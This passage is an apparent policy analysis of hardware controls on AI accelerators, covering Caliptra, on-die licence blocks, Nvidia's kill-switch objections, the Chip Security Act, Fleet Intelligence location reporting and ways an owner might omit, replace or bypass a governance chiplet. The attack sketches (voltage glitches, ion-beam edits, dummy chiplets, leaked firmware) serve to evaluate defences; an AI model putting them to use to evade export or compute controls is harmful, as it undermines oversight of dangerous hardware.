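None of these statements shows that a particular AI accelerator contains Caliptra. Some may well contain it, since vendors often say little about their security hardware, but a regulator could not assume that Nvidia's accelerators have it just because Nvidia helped found the project.

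The phrase "on the compute die" can also be ambiguous. The MI455X, for example, has eight compute dies and two more for cache and internal connections. A vendor could put one root of trust on one of these dies and have it check the others, but its signals would then cross between dies just as a chiplet's would. The vendor could instead put a copy on every compute die. Eight copies of Caliptra would take only about two square millimetres, but the vendor would have to make them act as one identity.

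### How far the precedent goes

Caliptra is good evidence that rival chip companies can agree on a common security block and publish it. The companies released its first specification in March 2024, less than two years after founding the project. CNAS's estimate that the technical work on its security module would take 18 months to four years therefore looks plausible, at least for identification and firmware checks.

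Caliptra's open design also allows outside review. In August and September 2023, the security firm NCC Group (2023) reviewed it for Microsoft under a programme of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs. The reviewers checked, among other things, whether an attacker could make measurements disappear without detection. NCC Group reported 26 vulnerabilities, which the Caliptra team addressed before the report came out. The process worked as supporters of open hardware would hope, but if a small block with a deliberately narrow job had 26 vulnerabilities, reviewers of a processor that also inspected AI workloads should expect to find many more.

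The comparison with a mandated governance chiplet is weaker when the owner is the suspect, because Caliptra mostly serves the owner's interests. Both the vendor and the owner sign its firmware, and a chip with the owner's key recorded in its fuses won't run firmware without the owner's signature. The owner can therefore reject an update, a choice that an operating licence would take away.

The CHIPS Alliance's threat model excludes attacks that involve opening the package or stripping away layers of the chip. It includes attacks from outside the package, such as disturbing the chip with voltage changes, but leaves the physical countermeasures to each vendor. Like other commercial security features, this approach is better suited to a chip owner who guards its own buildings than to an overseer who suspects the owner.

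The voluntary adoption of Caliptra does not show that companies would accept a mandate. Microsoft and Google wanted Caliptra because it helped them trust the chips they bought. They would have much less reason to demand a part that let somebody else switch those chips off.

Like other firmware attestation, Caliptra's does not show what a computation is for. Caliptra works mainly at start-up and during updates, so it has almost no effect on performance. A chiplet that checked workloads would have to work throughout the training run and use information that Caliptra does not receive.

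Finally, Caliptra's vendors share code, but each implements it in its own silicon. The CHIPS Alliance leaves them responsible for integration with the manufacturing process, physical countermeasures and certification. They have not had to agree on a common die's size, power supply, link to the compute die or manufacturer. Caliptra is therefore not evidence that rival vendors could fit the same physical part into all their packages.

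### The October 2026 sessions

The CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists a session on "package-granular attestation" in its preview of the Open Compute Project summit on 12–15 October 2026. "Package" here means a piece of software, not a chip package containing several dies. Speakers from Microsoft and KonaSense will propose a way to measure each separately updatable part of a server management controller's firmware, so that operators no longer have to treat the firmware as a single block. This would give an overseer a more detailed list of that controller's software, but it would not bring Caliptra any closer to supervising a multi-die accelerator.

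A session on key distribution is more relevant. Engineers from Marvell and Altera want Caliptra to be the sole certified source of data-encryption keys for a chip's other hardware blocks, including those that protect memory and PCIe traffic. Their aim is data security, and the session preview does not mention licensing. Still, if an accelerator could not use its memory without a key from Caliptra, a later design could withhold that key until Caliptra received a valid licence, which would let an on-die root of trust block unlicensed use.

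Google and AMD will present a procedure that lets data-centre operators and their tenants install their own identity certificates on a device, independently of the vendor's. The procedure cryptographically ties the new certificate request to the device's existing identity and measured firmware. A regulator could plausibly use the same procedure to enrol accelerators in a national register, although the speakers designed it for customers.

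### Thousands of small off-switches

Petrie's proposal focuses on blocking the accelerator from operating. It would place thousands of security blocks among the circuits that do the arithmetic, rather than use one block to control the whole accelerator. Each block would run its own licensing cycle, with its own random number and usage allowance, and perform a small task that the accelerator needs.

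A block's task can be very simple. Petrie gives the example of a switch that sends data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. When the switch's allowance runs out, it stops switching, and any calculation that depends on it goes wrong. Other blocks might handle part of an addition. To use the accelerator without a licence, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks while keeping their useful logic intact.

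Spreading the checks across thousands of circuits on the compute die reverses the usual problem in computer security, where the defender has to stop every attack and the attacker needs only one to succeed. A voltage glitch might trick a single circuit into skipping its check, but it would have to work on thousands of them in different places. Petrie suggests that the blocks make their checks at random times, so that one well-timed glitch cannot affect them all. An attacker could also edit the circuits with a focused ion beam, a laboratory tool that cuts and deposits material on a chip. But features on the most advanced chips are smaller than most such tools can resolve, and each accelerator would need thousands of precise edits.

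The size estimate comes mainly from the circuit that checks signatures:

- A compact signature checker needs about 9,000 gates. At four transistors each, that makes 36,000 transistors.
- A random number generator needs fewer than 100 gates, or 400 transistors. With the remaining logic, Petrie rounds the block to 40,000 transistors.
- 10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors.
- 400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.005, or 0.5% of the transistors in an H100.

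Petrie also treats 0.5% as the blocks' share of the die's area. The wiring that collects random numbers and delivers licences would add to that. The blocks would contain about 60 times as many transistors as the logic of the whole Caliptra subsystem, yet take up very little of the accelerator.

Petrie would also mix several designs on one chip, so that a flaw in one kind of block would not unlock the rest. One design uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in each block and gives the authority a copy. For each licence, the block picks 50 positions at random and requires the bits stored there. With monthly renewals and some allowance for restarts, the authority might issue 100 licences in five years and reveal at most 5,000 bits, half of the secret. An attacker who had recorded them all would know about 25 of the next 50 bits and have to guess the other 25, which have 2^25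 (about 34 million) possible combinations. If the block enforced a one-second wait between guesses, trying them all would take about a year.

Petrie describes a design and reports no fabricated silicon, prototype or trial layout in a real accelerator. He mainly aims to stop a secret group with perhaps $1 billion to spend from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. He treats an open attempt by a state as a harder case. Nobody has yet tried either attack on a working version.

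Thousands of blocks would also create problems that a single gate would not. Petrie acknowledges that a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work, and expects ordinary chip-testing methods to deal with it. The blocks would have to be very reliable. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year, and any failure made the accelerator unusable, about 1% of accelerators would fail each year, or about 1,000 in a fleet of 100,000.

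Licensing would also become a much bigger job, because the same fleet would contain a billion security blocks. With seven-day licences and a separate signature for every block, the authority would have to produce about 1,650 signatures a second, compared with one every six seconds if each accelerator had a single gate. The random numbers would fill 16 gigabytes instead of 1.6 megabytes. One signature could cover many random numbers, but each block would then need extra circuits to confirm that its number was among them.

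### The price of deep integration

Spreading the blocks through the compute die makes them difficult to attack, but it also makes the system difficult for outsiders to audit. Reviewing one 40,000-transistor block would be easy enough, but the off-switch works only if no useful computation on the accelerator can bypass the blocks. Petrie recognizes that an attacker might rewrite a workload to use only ungated circuits, and he proposes auditing the chip's physical layout as a remedy. Auditors would then have to examine the vendor's secret design, which supporters of a common chiplet hoped to avoid. Scanning finished chips for hidden backdoors would also expose the whole compute die.

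Confining the security hardware to one auditable area would limit exposure, but it would also give an attacker a single target. The design would therefore lose much of the protection that thousands of separate blocks provide.

Deep integration also makes the design less portable, as Petrie and Aarne point out. Vendors could all use the same code for each block, but each vendor would have to decide which circuits the blocks should control, fit the blocks in without slowing the chip down, and repeat much of this work for each new architecture. Caliptra is easier to move between chips because it is a self-contained block with a defined interface, but for the same reason it controls much less of what the chip does.

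Above all, outsiders would depend entirely on the vendor, which would place the security blocks and wire the authority's public key into them. With Caliptra, the vendor also signs the factory certificate that establishes the chip's identity. A dishonest vendor could leave some circuits ungated, wire a different key into one batch, or certify a key that did not belong to a genuine chip. The CHIPS Alliance warns vendors to consider whether their own factory equipment could put the same secret into several devices. With a chiplet, a second manufacturer could make the security part, but the accelerator's vendor would still have to connect it honestly.

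Petrie and Aarne note that integration prevents anyone from diverting accelerators before the factory adds the security hardware, because that hardware is on the same mask (the template for printing a chip's circuits) as the rest of the die. This would suit a government that trusts the vendor and worries about the buyers, such as the United States when it restricts exports of American-designed accelerators, but a government that distrusts the vendor would still have no independent part to check.

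## The case against mandating control hardware, and what vendors have accepted

Many opponents of a mandate would object to a licence check on the compute die as strongly as to a governance chiplet, because they do not want anyone but the owner to control a chip. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI accelerators, has argued this most forcefully. In late 2026, however, it announced that some foreign customers would have to report where their accelerators are. It has not accepted any power to disable them, so objections to location reporting and to disabling need separate answers.

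### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

In the summer of 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, an internet regulator, called Nvidia to a meeting about the H20, an accelerator Nvidia made for the Chinese market that complied with US export rules. The regulator claimed that American experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* reports that the regulator also demanded documentation of the alleged backdoor.

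Nvidia denied the accusation that August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which was also aimed at Americans who wanted the government to require such controls. It says that people rely on Nvidia's processors in systems including MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and calls built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Governments and companies hurried to fix Spectre and Meltdown, two serious CPU flaws, and Nvidia argues that it would make no sense to create a new weakness on purpose. It adds that good security relies on several layers of protection, whereas a kill switch gives an attacker one point from which to shut down the whole system.

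In the post, Nvidia also objects to the loss of consent. Some supporters of control hardware compare it to the feature that lets people erase a stolen phone remotely. Nvidia replies that the phone's owner chooses and controls that feature. It compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

The warning about attackers is serious, because they could use a disabling function to stop accelerators whose owners have done nothing wrong. But the post makes little distinction between a secret backdoor and a published licence check. Anyone buying an accelerator with an openly designed governance chiplet would know about the check beforehand. CNAS also proposed its security module only for high-performance data-centre chips, so it would not be in the processors inside cars and scanners, though it could be in data centres where a hospital rents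 computing. If an attacker blocked licence renewals, operators would have until their current licences ran out to respond.

Some chip companies already sell a commercial version of this control. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that some firms offer "operating licenses" that let them remotely deactivate certain chip features. Customers accept those terms when they buy the product, but a government licence for the whole accelerator would be a much larger imposition.

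Publishing the design does not answer the objection about consent, because an owner could read every line of a licence check and still be unable to refuse it. Supporters of a mandate have to argue that the danger to other people justifies overriding the owner, which is how governments justify requiring permits for explosives.

Location reporting raises a smaller problem. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that checking an accelerator's location by timing its replies requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. The accelerator keeps running regardless of the result.

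### The Clipper chip

Nvidia cites the Clipper chip as proof that government-backed control hardware fails. The US government introduced the chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls, using a secret algorithm from the National Security Agency. Every chip had its own key, and the government would keep a copy in escrow, split between two agencies. During a call, the chip sent a block of data identifying itself, so that officials with legal authority could fetch the key and listen.

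In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could easily fake the extra block and the receiving chip would accept it. The two callers could then use the government's strong encryption without giving the government access. Industry and privacy groups opposed the scheme, few private buyers wanted the chip, and the government gave up on it within a few years.

CNAS agrees that Clipper was a bad design and compares it with Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks. The module allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run. This restricts the owner too, but the module also protects the owner's data and makes the device less attractive to thieves. CNAS concludes that whether such hardware is acceptable depends on its design. But Apple's customers could choose another phone, so their acceptance is weak evidence of how they would react to a legal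 requirement.

The comparison between Clipper and a governance chiplet fails in several respects. Clipper was meant to let officials read private communications, and anyone who stole the escrowed keys could have read them too. A chiplet's licensing authority would hold a signing key, which can approve an accelerator's operation but cannot decrypt the owner's data. The chiplet's design would also be public. Clipper was voluntary, so buyers could choose encryption that the government had no keys to, whereas a company that wants to train a frontier model has far fewer alternatives to an American accelerator.

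Clipper is a better precedent for how people behave when they have alternatives. Foreign governments might reject an accelerator that Washington can switch off, as private buyers rejected Clipper. The flaw Blaze discovered is also relevant to any control hardware in the owner's hands, because it let users keep the benefit of the chip while escaping the control. An owner attacking a governance chiplet would be trying to do the same.

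### What the Chip Security Act would require

The main bill in this dispute, the Chip Security Act, would not require a governance chiplet. Members of both parties introduced it in Congress in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting American AI chips to China. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. It also suggests that such mechanisms could allow more flexible export controls, with faster and larger shipments to more countries.

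Later drafts made the requirement easier to meet. A July 2025 House text lists periodic on-site audits as an example mechanism. An August amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) requires location verification using technology that is "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. It also allows a year to comply, up from 180 days in the original, according to Transformer.

The June 2026 text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) keeps the one-year deadline for the Secretary of Commerce to require a security mechanism for every covered chip exported to a foreign country or transferred within one. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to a Reuters report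 in The Standard.

A company could meet the verification requirement through inspections, sworn statements, or signals that reveal a chip's location when it connects, according to Infobae's retelling of an MIT Technology Review article. The signal would be the hardest to evade. The same account cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, which concluded in September 2026 that it would also be the cheapest.

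Of the four functions of hardware-enabled oversight, the Act covers only identification and location. Infobae reports that it would give the government no power to disable a diverted chip. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the Act defers measures, such as slowing a chip down, until the government has studied their feasibility. The Act also requires the Commerce Secretary to ensure that the mechanisms do not add exploitable vulnerabilities, which partly answers Nvidia's concern. But CSIS criticizes the Act for not specifying how officials would verify a chip's location if someone compromised the protected environment that signs the reports.

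### Is location tracking untested?

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026) opposes "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". The association, which includes Nvidia, says that its members support export controls and oppose smuggling, but that Congress should not rush complex and costly security features into law. In a July 2025 letter, it and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full review of feasibility and standards before any legislation.

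The industry's concern about time is reasonable if the law requires new circuits. Transformer reports that major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years, far longer than the 180 days in the original bill. But the bill does not require new circuits, and Petrie told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows its processors already contain the key needed for signed location replies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group that supports location verification, estimates that Nvidia could introduce the feature in as little as six months and that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million.

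The servers that send the timed challenges would add to the cost. IAPS expects 100 to 500 to be enough, at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. These are supporters' estimates, and nobody has operated such a network for a government at that scale.

Developers have demonstrated working prototypes of location verification on Nvidia's H100. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". It accuses the trade associations of demanding proof at global scale before the law takes effect while opposing the deployment that would provide it. Reuters reported in 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips and others in its data centres. Google, though, has complete access to those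 buildings and no reason to falsify the chips' locations.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, says that Nvidia was more positive in private. According to Infobae, he said company representatives told him in technical discussions that they could certainly meet the anti-smuggling requirements, but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so the account rests on his recollection, though Nvidia's later products make it plausible.

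The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the Act, concedes that software and firmware checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but says such hardware would probably need much more research. It still considers software checks a strong, low-cost deterrent, especially for large data centres, where smugglers would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips.

The industry's objection therefore applies much more strongly to a governance chiplet than to the Act. Companies have tested location software, but the chiplet would be new hardware and could fairly be called "untested".

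### Foreign buyers

The Semiconductor Industry Association also warns that the Act could reduce global trust in American chips, and CSIS makes a similar argument. Transformer describes how the policy could be self-defeating if foreign governments distrust tracked chips and buy from Huawei, the Chinese technology company, leaving fewer accelerators under American rules. When Transformer made this point in 2025, Huawei was still well behind its American competitors in quality and volume.

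China's regulator showed this suspicion when it demanded an explanation from Nvidia, even though no law required tracking and Nvidia denied having added any. In December 2025, TRT World reported a further backlash in Beijing against the push for location tools. But the regulator also has other reasons to discourage reliance on American accelerators, so its complaints may not predict how Malaysia or France would react.

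China is also a poor measure of the sales that vendors would lose because of tracking. US export controls already keep Nvidia from selling its best accelerators there, and the company said in August 2026 that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero. It still sells other products, and Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* puts sales of less advanced chips to the region at $2.4 billion in the three months to October.

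Many other buyers may be unable to get accelerators at all unless the chips are tracked. CNAS argues that the United States applies export controls so broadly partly because officials cannot tell who holds a chip after export. The broad controls burden harmless customers and encourage foreign companies to remove American firms from their supply chains. In November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. A Malaysian data centre that could prove its accelerators had not moved might well prefer tracking to the restriction. But the bill stated only a hope that exports would become easier, and the government could require tracking without relaxing any controls.

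Fear of a disabling function is much better founded, because a foreign buyer whose accelerators needed a weekly licence from Washington would depend on American policy for as long as it used them. That policy can change quickly. In December 2025 President Trump said he would permit exports to China of the H200, a more powerful accelerator than the H20, and a year later Congress was considering new limits on sales there. Requiring several governments to sign each licence, as the flexHEG researchers suggest, would reassure some buyers, but those governments would have to agree on who may use an accelerator.

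### What Nvidia now requires

Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, began as optional software. In December 2025 Nvidia advertised it as an "opt-in" program that data-centre operators would install themselves to monitor their accelerators. An Nvidia official said it could estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, the same basic method that the Act's supporters recommend. Nvidia told Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling.

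The software became generally available in May 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program on each server collects measurements without changing anything and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The software supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. For Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it can use cryptographic attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine and its configuration unaltered. It does not offer attestation for Hopper, which includes the H100, even though the location prototypes used signed replies from H100s.

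On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the tool, which is free, compulsory for some customers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the requirement applies to non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI computing. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that these companies will use the tool to show Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still in their authorized locations. It says the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a number that could fit in one very large data centre.

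Nvidia's public account of smuggling had also changed. In 2025 its chief executive said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. In October 2026 the company said the diversion that authorities and reporters had found was "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing power China already had. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December the company conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with its chips into China.

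The new requirement is consistent with Nvidia's statement against kill switches, because Fleet Intelligence only reports. But it weakens the statement's point about consent. In 2025 Nvidia contrasted hardware controls with optional software that the user controls, but a foreign neocloud must now install Fleet Intelligence as a condition of doing business.

It is unclear how strictly Nvidia will enforce this. TecnoAndroid found no start date or description of how auditors would verify locations, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no published penalties. A smuggler could leave the program off a stolen server. If an entire customer site stopped reporting, Nvidia could send an inspector and refuse further sales, but it could not stop the missing accelerators from running.

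Location reports also cannot reveal some violations. A Chinese company can rent accelerators in a foreign data centre without moving any hardware, so every location report would be correct. The Commerce Department introduced rules on such remote access in November 2026, and Nvidia says it will apply them worldwide. Enforcing them requires knowing who the customer is, which Fleet Intelligence was not designed to establish.

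Nvidia's change of policy therefore supports hardware-enabled oversight in general more than it supports the chiplet. It suggests that vendors will accept identification and location reporting under enough pressure, but Nvidia provides both with software and the security circuits already in its accelerators. To be worth adding, a chiplet would have to offer much stronger protection against cheating, or functions the existing system lacks, such as workload verification and licensing.

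### The Act in December 2026, and Foster's next bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that implementing it would cost the government $12 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money. That figure excludes chipmakers' costs.

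Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. By November the Senate's version included it and two other bills on chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The White House had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

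On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three bills in the final defence package. Eastland reports that Scott's was the last approval needed from congressional leaders, and that the bills had changed little in the negotiations. According to Eastland, exported AI chips would need either location tracking or an inventory-monitoring mechanism. Congress had not yet released or passed the final text, but the Act's prospects were good, since a defence authorization act has passed every year for half a century.

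Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected President Trump to sign almost anything in the package because he wanted its military spending, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Companies can still get such proposals removed, however. In 2025 Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort, with White House support, to remove a bill from the defence package that would have given American customers priority for AI chips.

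Foster wants to go further than the Act he co-sponsored. His 2025 plan included preventing diverted chips from starting up, according to Lilly in *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips*, but the Act left that function out. He now says he will introduce a bill in 2027 requiring licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to check its licence before connecting. Infobae's account does not specify what hardware would perform the check, how long a licence would last, or whether the rule would apply inside the United States.

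If Foster's bill resembles that description, it would be the first of these measures to need something like the chiplet's licensing function. Nvidia's objection to kill switches would also apply directly to the bill, which it did not quite do with the Chip Security Act.

### Routes to adoption

Large customers can get a security feature adopted without a law, as Google and Microsoft did with Caliptra, but only if the feature serves them. A cloud company might accept usage reports, but its own customers would first have to want proof that it was following safety rules.

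Sellers can also set conditions, as Nvidia has done. A headline in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that cloud providers there must join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners. A company can introduce such terms much faster than Congress can pass a law, but it can also withdraw them, and they do not bind competing vendors or black-market buyers.

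Export conditions would give vendors a stronger incentive to develop new hardware. CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department specify security and governance features and exempt chips that include them from new export restrictions. A vendor could then recover the cost of a chiplet through sales it would otherwise lose. In October 2023, the department asked for ideas about exempting chips with hardware that could limit the training of large models.

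This bargain depends on strict export controls, because a vendor that can already sell freely gains nothing from an exemption. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that location verification makes sense only while Washington wants to restrict China's access to chips. Export conditions would also not cover accelerators that stay in the United States, and other countries would probably see the chiplet as a tool of American policy.

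Congress could cover domestic accelerators with a statute that applied to every chip above a certain performance level. It could also require all American vendors to use the same open design, which they might otherwise refuse to do. The Chip Security Act does neither, since it applies to exports and leaves the choice of technology open. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund counts this flexibility among the Act's advantages because data centres without internet connections could use audits. A law requiring one chiplet would lose that advantage. American law could also do little to control accelerators that Chinese companies design and make for use in China.

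Only an international agreement could put the chiplet into every country's accelerators, including those made in China. It would also come closest to flexHEG's original purpose of helping rival states trust each other's restraint. Beijing's reaction to unproven claims about the H20 suggests that China would reject a control part that Americans had designed alone. The governments would need to agree on the design, the factories and the licensing authority, probably before vendors began changing their accelerators.

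Export conditions seem the most realistic way to get a first chiplet built, because they offer vendors something in return, but they are a poor way to reach universal coverage. A government could pay for an open prototype now and decide whether to mandate it after engineers have tested it. CNAS likewise recommends promoting simple mechanisms, such as country-level location checks, immediately and funding research on more demanding ones.

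### How long a chiplet would take

Even if vendors cooperated fully, the chiplet would take years to matter. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that redesigning the leading accelerators would take one to four years. Their estimate is rough because Nvidia does not publish its engineering timelines. They mention sources that put a major architectural change at three years.

Their other figure is the 2.7 to 3.9 years that new accelerators take to displace the previous generation from frontier development. It comes from an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends. Adding the two periods gives 3.7 to 7.9 years. The dates below assume that manufacturers began active work in December 2026.

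| Time to redesign accelerators | Time to displace older ones | Total | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.7 years | 3.7 years | August 2030 |
| 3 years | 2.7 to 3.9 years | 5.7 to 6.9 years | August 2032 to November 2033 |
| 4 years | 3.9 years | 7.9 years | November 2034 |

The one-year case seems optimistic for a chiplet that controls the accelerator, because engineers would have to agree on the common part, connect it to each compute die and choose a function for it to gate. A chiplet that only reported the accelerator's identity might need fewer changes. The displacement time is also uncertain, since it depends on companies continuing to add computing power at the recent rate. If growth slows, older accelerators will make up a significant share of total computing power for longer.

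No manufacturer is known to have started, so these dates are early even for a quick redesign. If Foster's licensing bill became law at the end of 2027 and the Commerce Department took another year to write the rules, vendors that waited for the rules would start in December 2028. The range would then move to between August 2032 and November 2036. The Chip Security Act, which would require much less, had already spent almost 19 months in Congress by December 2026.

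The older accelerators could still be dangerous after developers stop using them for frontier models. CNAS points out that better algorithms reduce the amount and quality of hardware needed to reach a given dangerous capability. Accelerators too slow to train the best model of 2034 might still train one that would have worried governments in 2026. Overseeing them would require inspections, software or a part that engineers could retrofit.

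Petrie and Aarne originally wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, because developers were planning to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030 and might keep using them afterwards. A chiplet in the package will be ready too late for most of that construction. A replacement network interface controller or a card in a spare slot could be added to existing servers sooner. New firmware could also be installed sooner, requiring an accelerator to get periodic permission from its manufacturer or a regulator, if the company that holds the firmware's signing key cooperates. These faster options give an owner more opportunities to interfere than a chiplet would.

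## Whether a separate die could be removed, replaced or bypassed

A governance chiplet in a sealed package would be harder for an owner to reach than a card in a server slot, but easier than a circuit on the compute die. Petrie and Aarne expect attackers to find it much harder to modify signals that stay within the main chip. The wires inside an advanced die are tiny and lie among many other layers of circuitry, while a signal between two dies leaves through larger metal contacts and crosses the package. The chiplet is also a separate part until assembly, so someone can leave it out or replace it.

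This is the main technical objection to separate silicon, and it is sound. How much it matters depends on what the accelerator can do without a genuine chiplet and on who wants to get rid of the chiplet.

### Four kinds of attack

The chiplet could be left out from the start. A packaging company, or a vendor doing a favour for a customer, could bond the compute dies and memory to the interposer without it. Few owners could do this themselves, since it takes a packaging line and a supply of loose compute dies, but a government with its own chip industry already has the packaging line. A security block built into the compute die avoids this problem. For a chiplet to be as secure against omission, its designers would have to make the compute die useless without it, or overseers would have to make sure that no loose dies go missing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares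 a registry that follows each chip from fabrication to destruction with the accounting that inspectors do for nuclear material. For a governance chiplet, the registry would have to cover bare dies as well as finished accelerators. Factories discard some dies as faulty, so a limited number could be stolen and recorded as scrap.

Someone could also replace the chiplet with an imitation that approves everything. The defence is the two-way authentication described in the licensing cycle, with different keys for every accelerator. The chiplet also has to check the compute die, so that nobody can attach a genuine chiplet to a harmless device and have it keep sending good reports.

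Authentication proves only that a part holds the right key, and a dishonest factory could put that key into a chiplet with altered circuits. *ToSHI*, a survey of security risks in multi-die packages by Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues, explains why buyers struggle to rule this out. A company that buys chiplets sees neither their layout files nor their test patterns, so only the designer can validate the chiplets. The survey found no independent body that does so. A published design would largely solve this problem for a governance chiplet.

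Inspectors would still have to take packages apart to compare the silicon with the design. Petrie recommends imaging a statistical sample of chips, which can be fairly small if the cheating is widespread. If 1% of the accelerators in a large fleet had altered chiplets, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% had altered chiplets, the chance would fall to about 26%. Sampling would also miss any accelerators that inspectors don't know about.

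An attacker might read or change messages on the link between the dies without tampering with either die. To prevent this, the dies have to encrypt and authenticate each message, so that the receiving die rejects anything altered or repeated. Encryption cannot stop an attacker from cutting the link, so the accelerator has to treat a lack of messages as a refusal. Vashistha and colleagues found that version 1.0 of UCIe relied on the existing security of PCIe and CXL and did not otherwise specify how to secure a package. The UCIe Consortium's 2023 tutorial includes authentication of chiplet firmware, but vendors would still have to agree on how to protect this link.

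Finally, a genuine chiplet with an intact link could still receive false information. If the compute die reports only a tenth of the operations it performed, encrypting the link will not expose the error. Ansari considers existing performance counters the weakest basis for measuring use against a determined opponent, because firmware can access them and engineers designed them for debugging. Petrie and Aarne have a similar worry about server management modules, which sit off the main data path and so depend on readings that an attacker can more easily fake. The chiplet needs to measure something itself or use several independent sources that an attacker would have to falsify together.

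### Detecting a missing chiplet and stopping the accelerator

If the chiplet can prove its identity but controls nothing, an owner can disconnect it and the accelerator will keep working. The owner can no longer send valid attestations, so a regulator who expects a weekly report will notice. Authentication therefore detects a missing chiplet only if someone expects reports from it, which no one does from a secret data centre.

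Gating closes this gap, and the easiest way to add it is to have the compute die enforce it. Before starting work, the compute die would request a signed approval from the chiplet, and it would stay off without one. This takes fairly little design work and keeps the accelerator's heavy data traffic away from the chiplet. But it puts the enforcement circuit on the compute die, inside the vendor's secret design, so outsiders have to trust the vendor not to have built in a bypass. If a debugging mode skips the check, even a perfect chiplet can't stop the compute die from running. A physical attacker would also have little reason to touch the chiplet, because the circuit that acts on its approvals is on the other die. The chiplet here mainly carries messages, and the vendor could have checked the licence on the compute die without adding another part.

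The chiplet can escape this dependence only by doing something that the compute die cannot do alone. Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", a component on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator, and one of their options is to build it as a chiplet next to the accelerator die. The interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box, which greatly reduces the need to trust the vendor's account of what happens inside. Leaving out the interlock would break the path, but an attacker might substitute a dummy that passes everything through, so the interlock should also encrypt the traffic with keys that a dummy would not have.

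That encryption helps only if the component at the other end of the path requires it. If the interlock were on the network connection, an accelerator with a dummy chiplet could not join a cluster of compliant accelerators, because their chiplets would reject its messages, but someone with 10,000 doctored accelerators could connect them to each other. An interlock on memory would be stricter, since an accelerator can do little useful AI work without memory. However, the memory stacks would have to reject any die that lacked a genuine chiplet's keys, which would require memory makers to cooperate, and the chiplet would have to handle the heaviest traffic in the package.

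The chiplet could instead guard a secret that the compute die needs, such as its firmware or the settings that tune its circuits, and decrypt it at start-up. Petrie and Aarne consider something similar for an enclosure that loses its key when somebody opens it. They doubt this would stop a sophisticated attacker, who would need to obtain the firmware only once to unlock every device. A disloyal employee of the manufacturer could leak the firmware.

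All these designs still depend on the vendor to make a compute die that lacks the gated function. Auditors would probably find it easier to confirm that the function is missing than to rule out a hidden bypass, because a memory interface takes up a visible part of a die, while a few transistors that disable a licence check could be anywhere among billions. Petrie's thousands of on-die security blocks would be harder to remove than any single gate, but auditors would have to examine the whole layout to verify them.

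### Sealing the package

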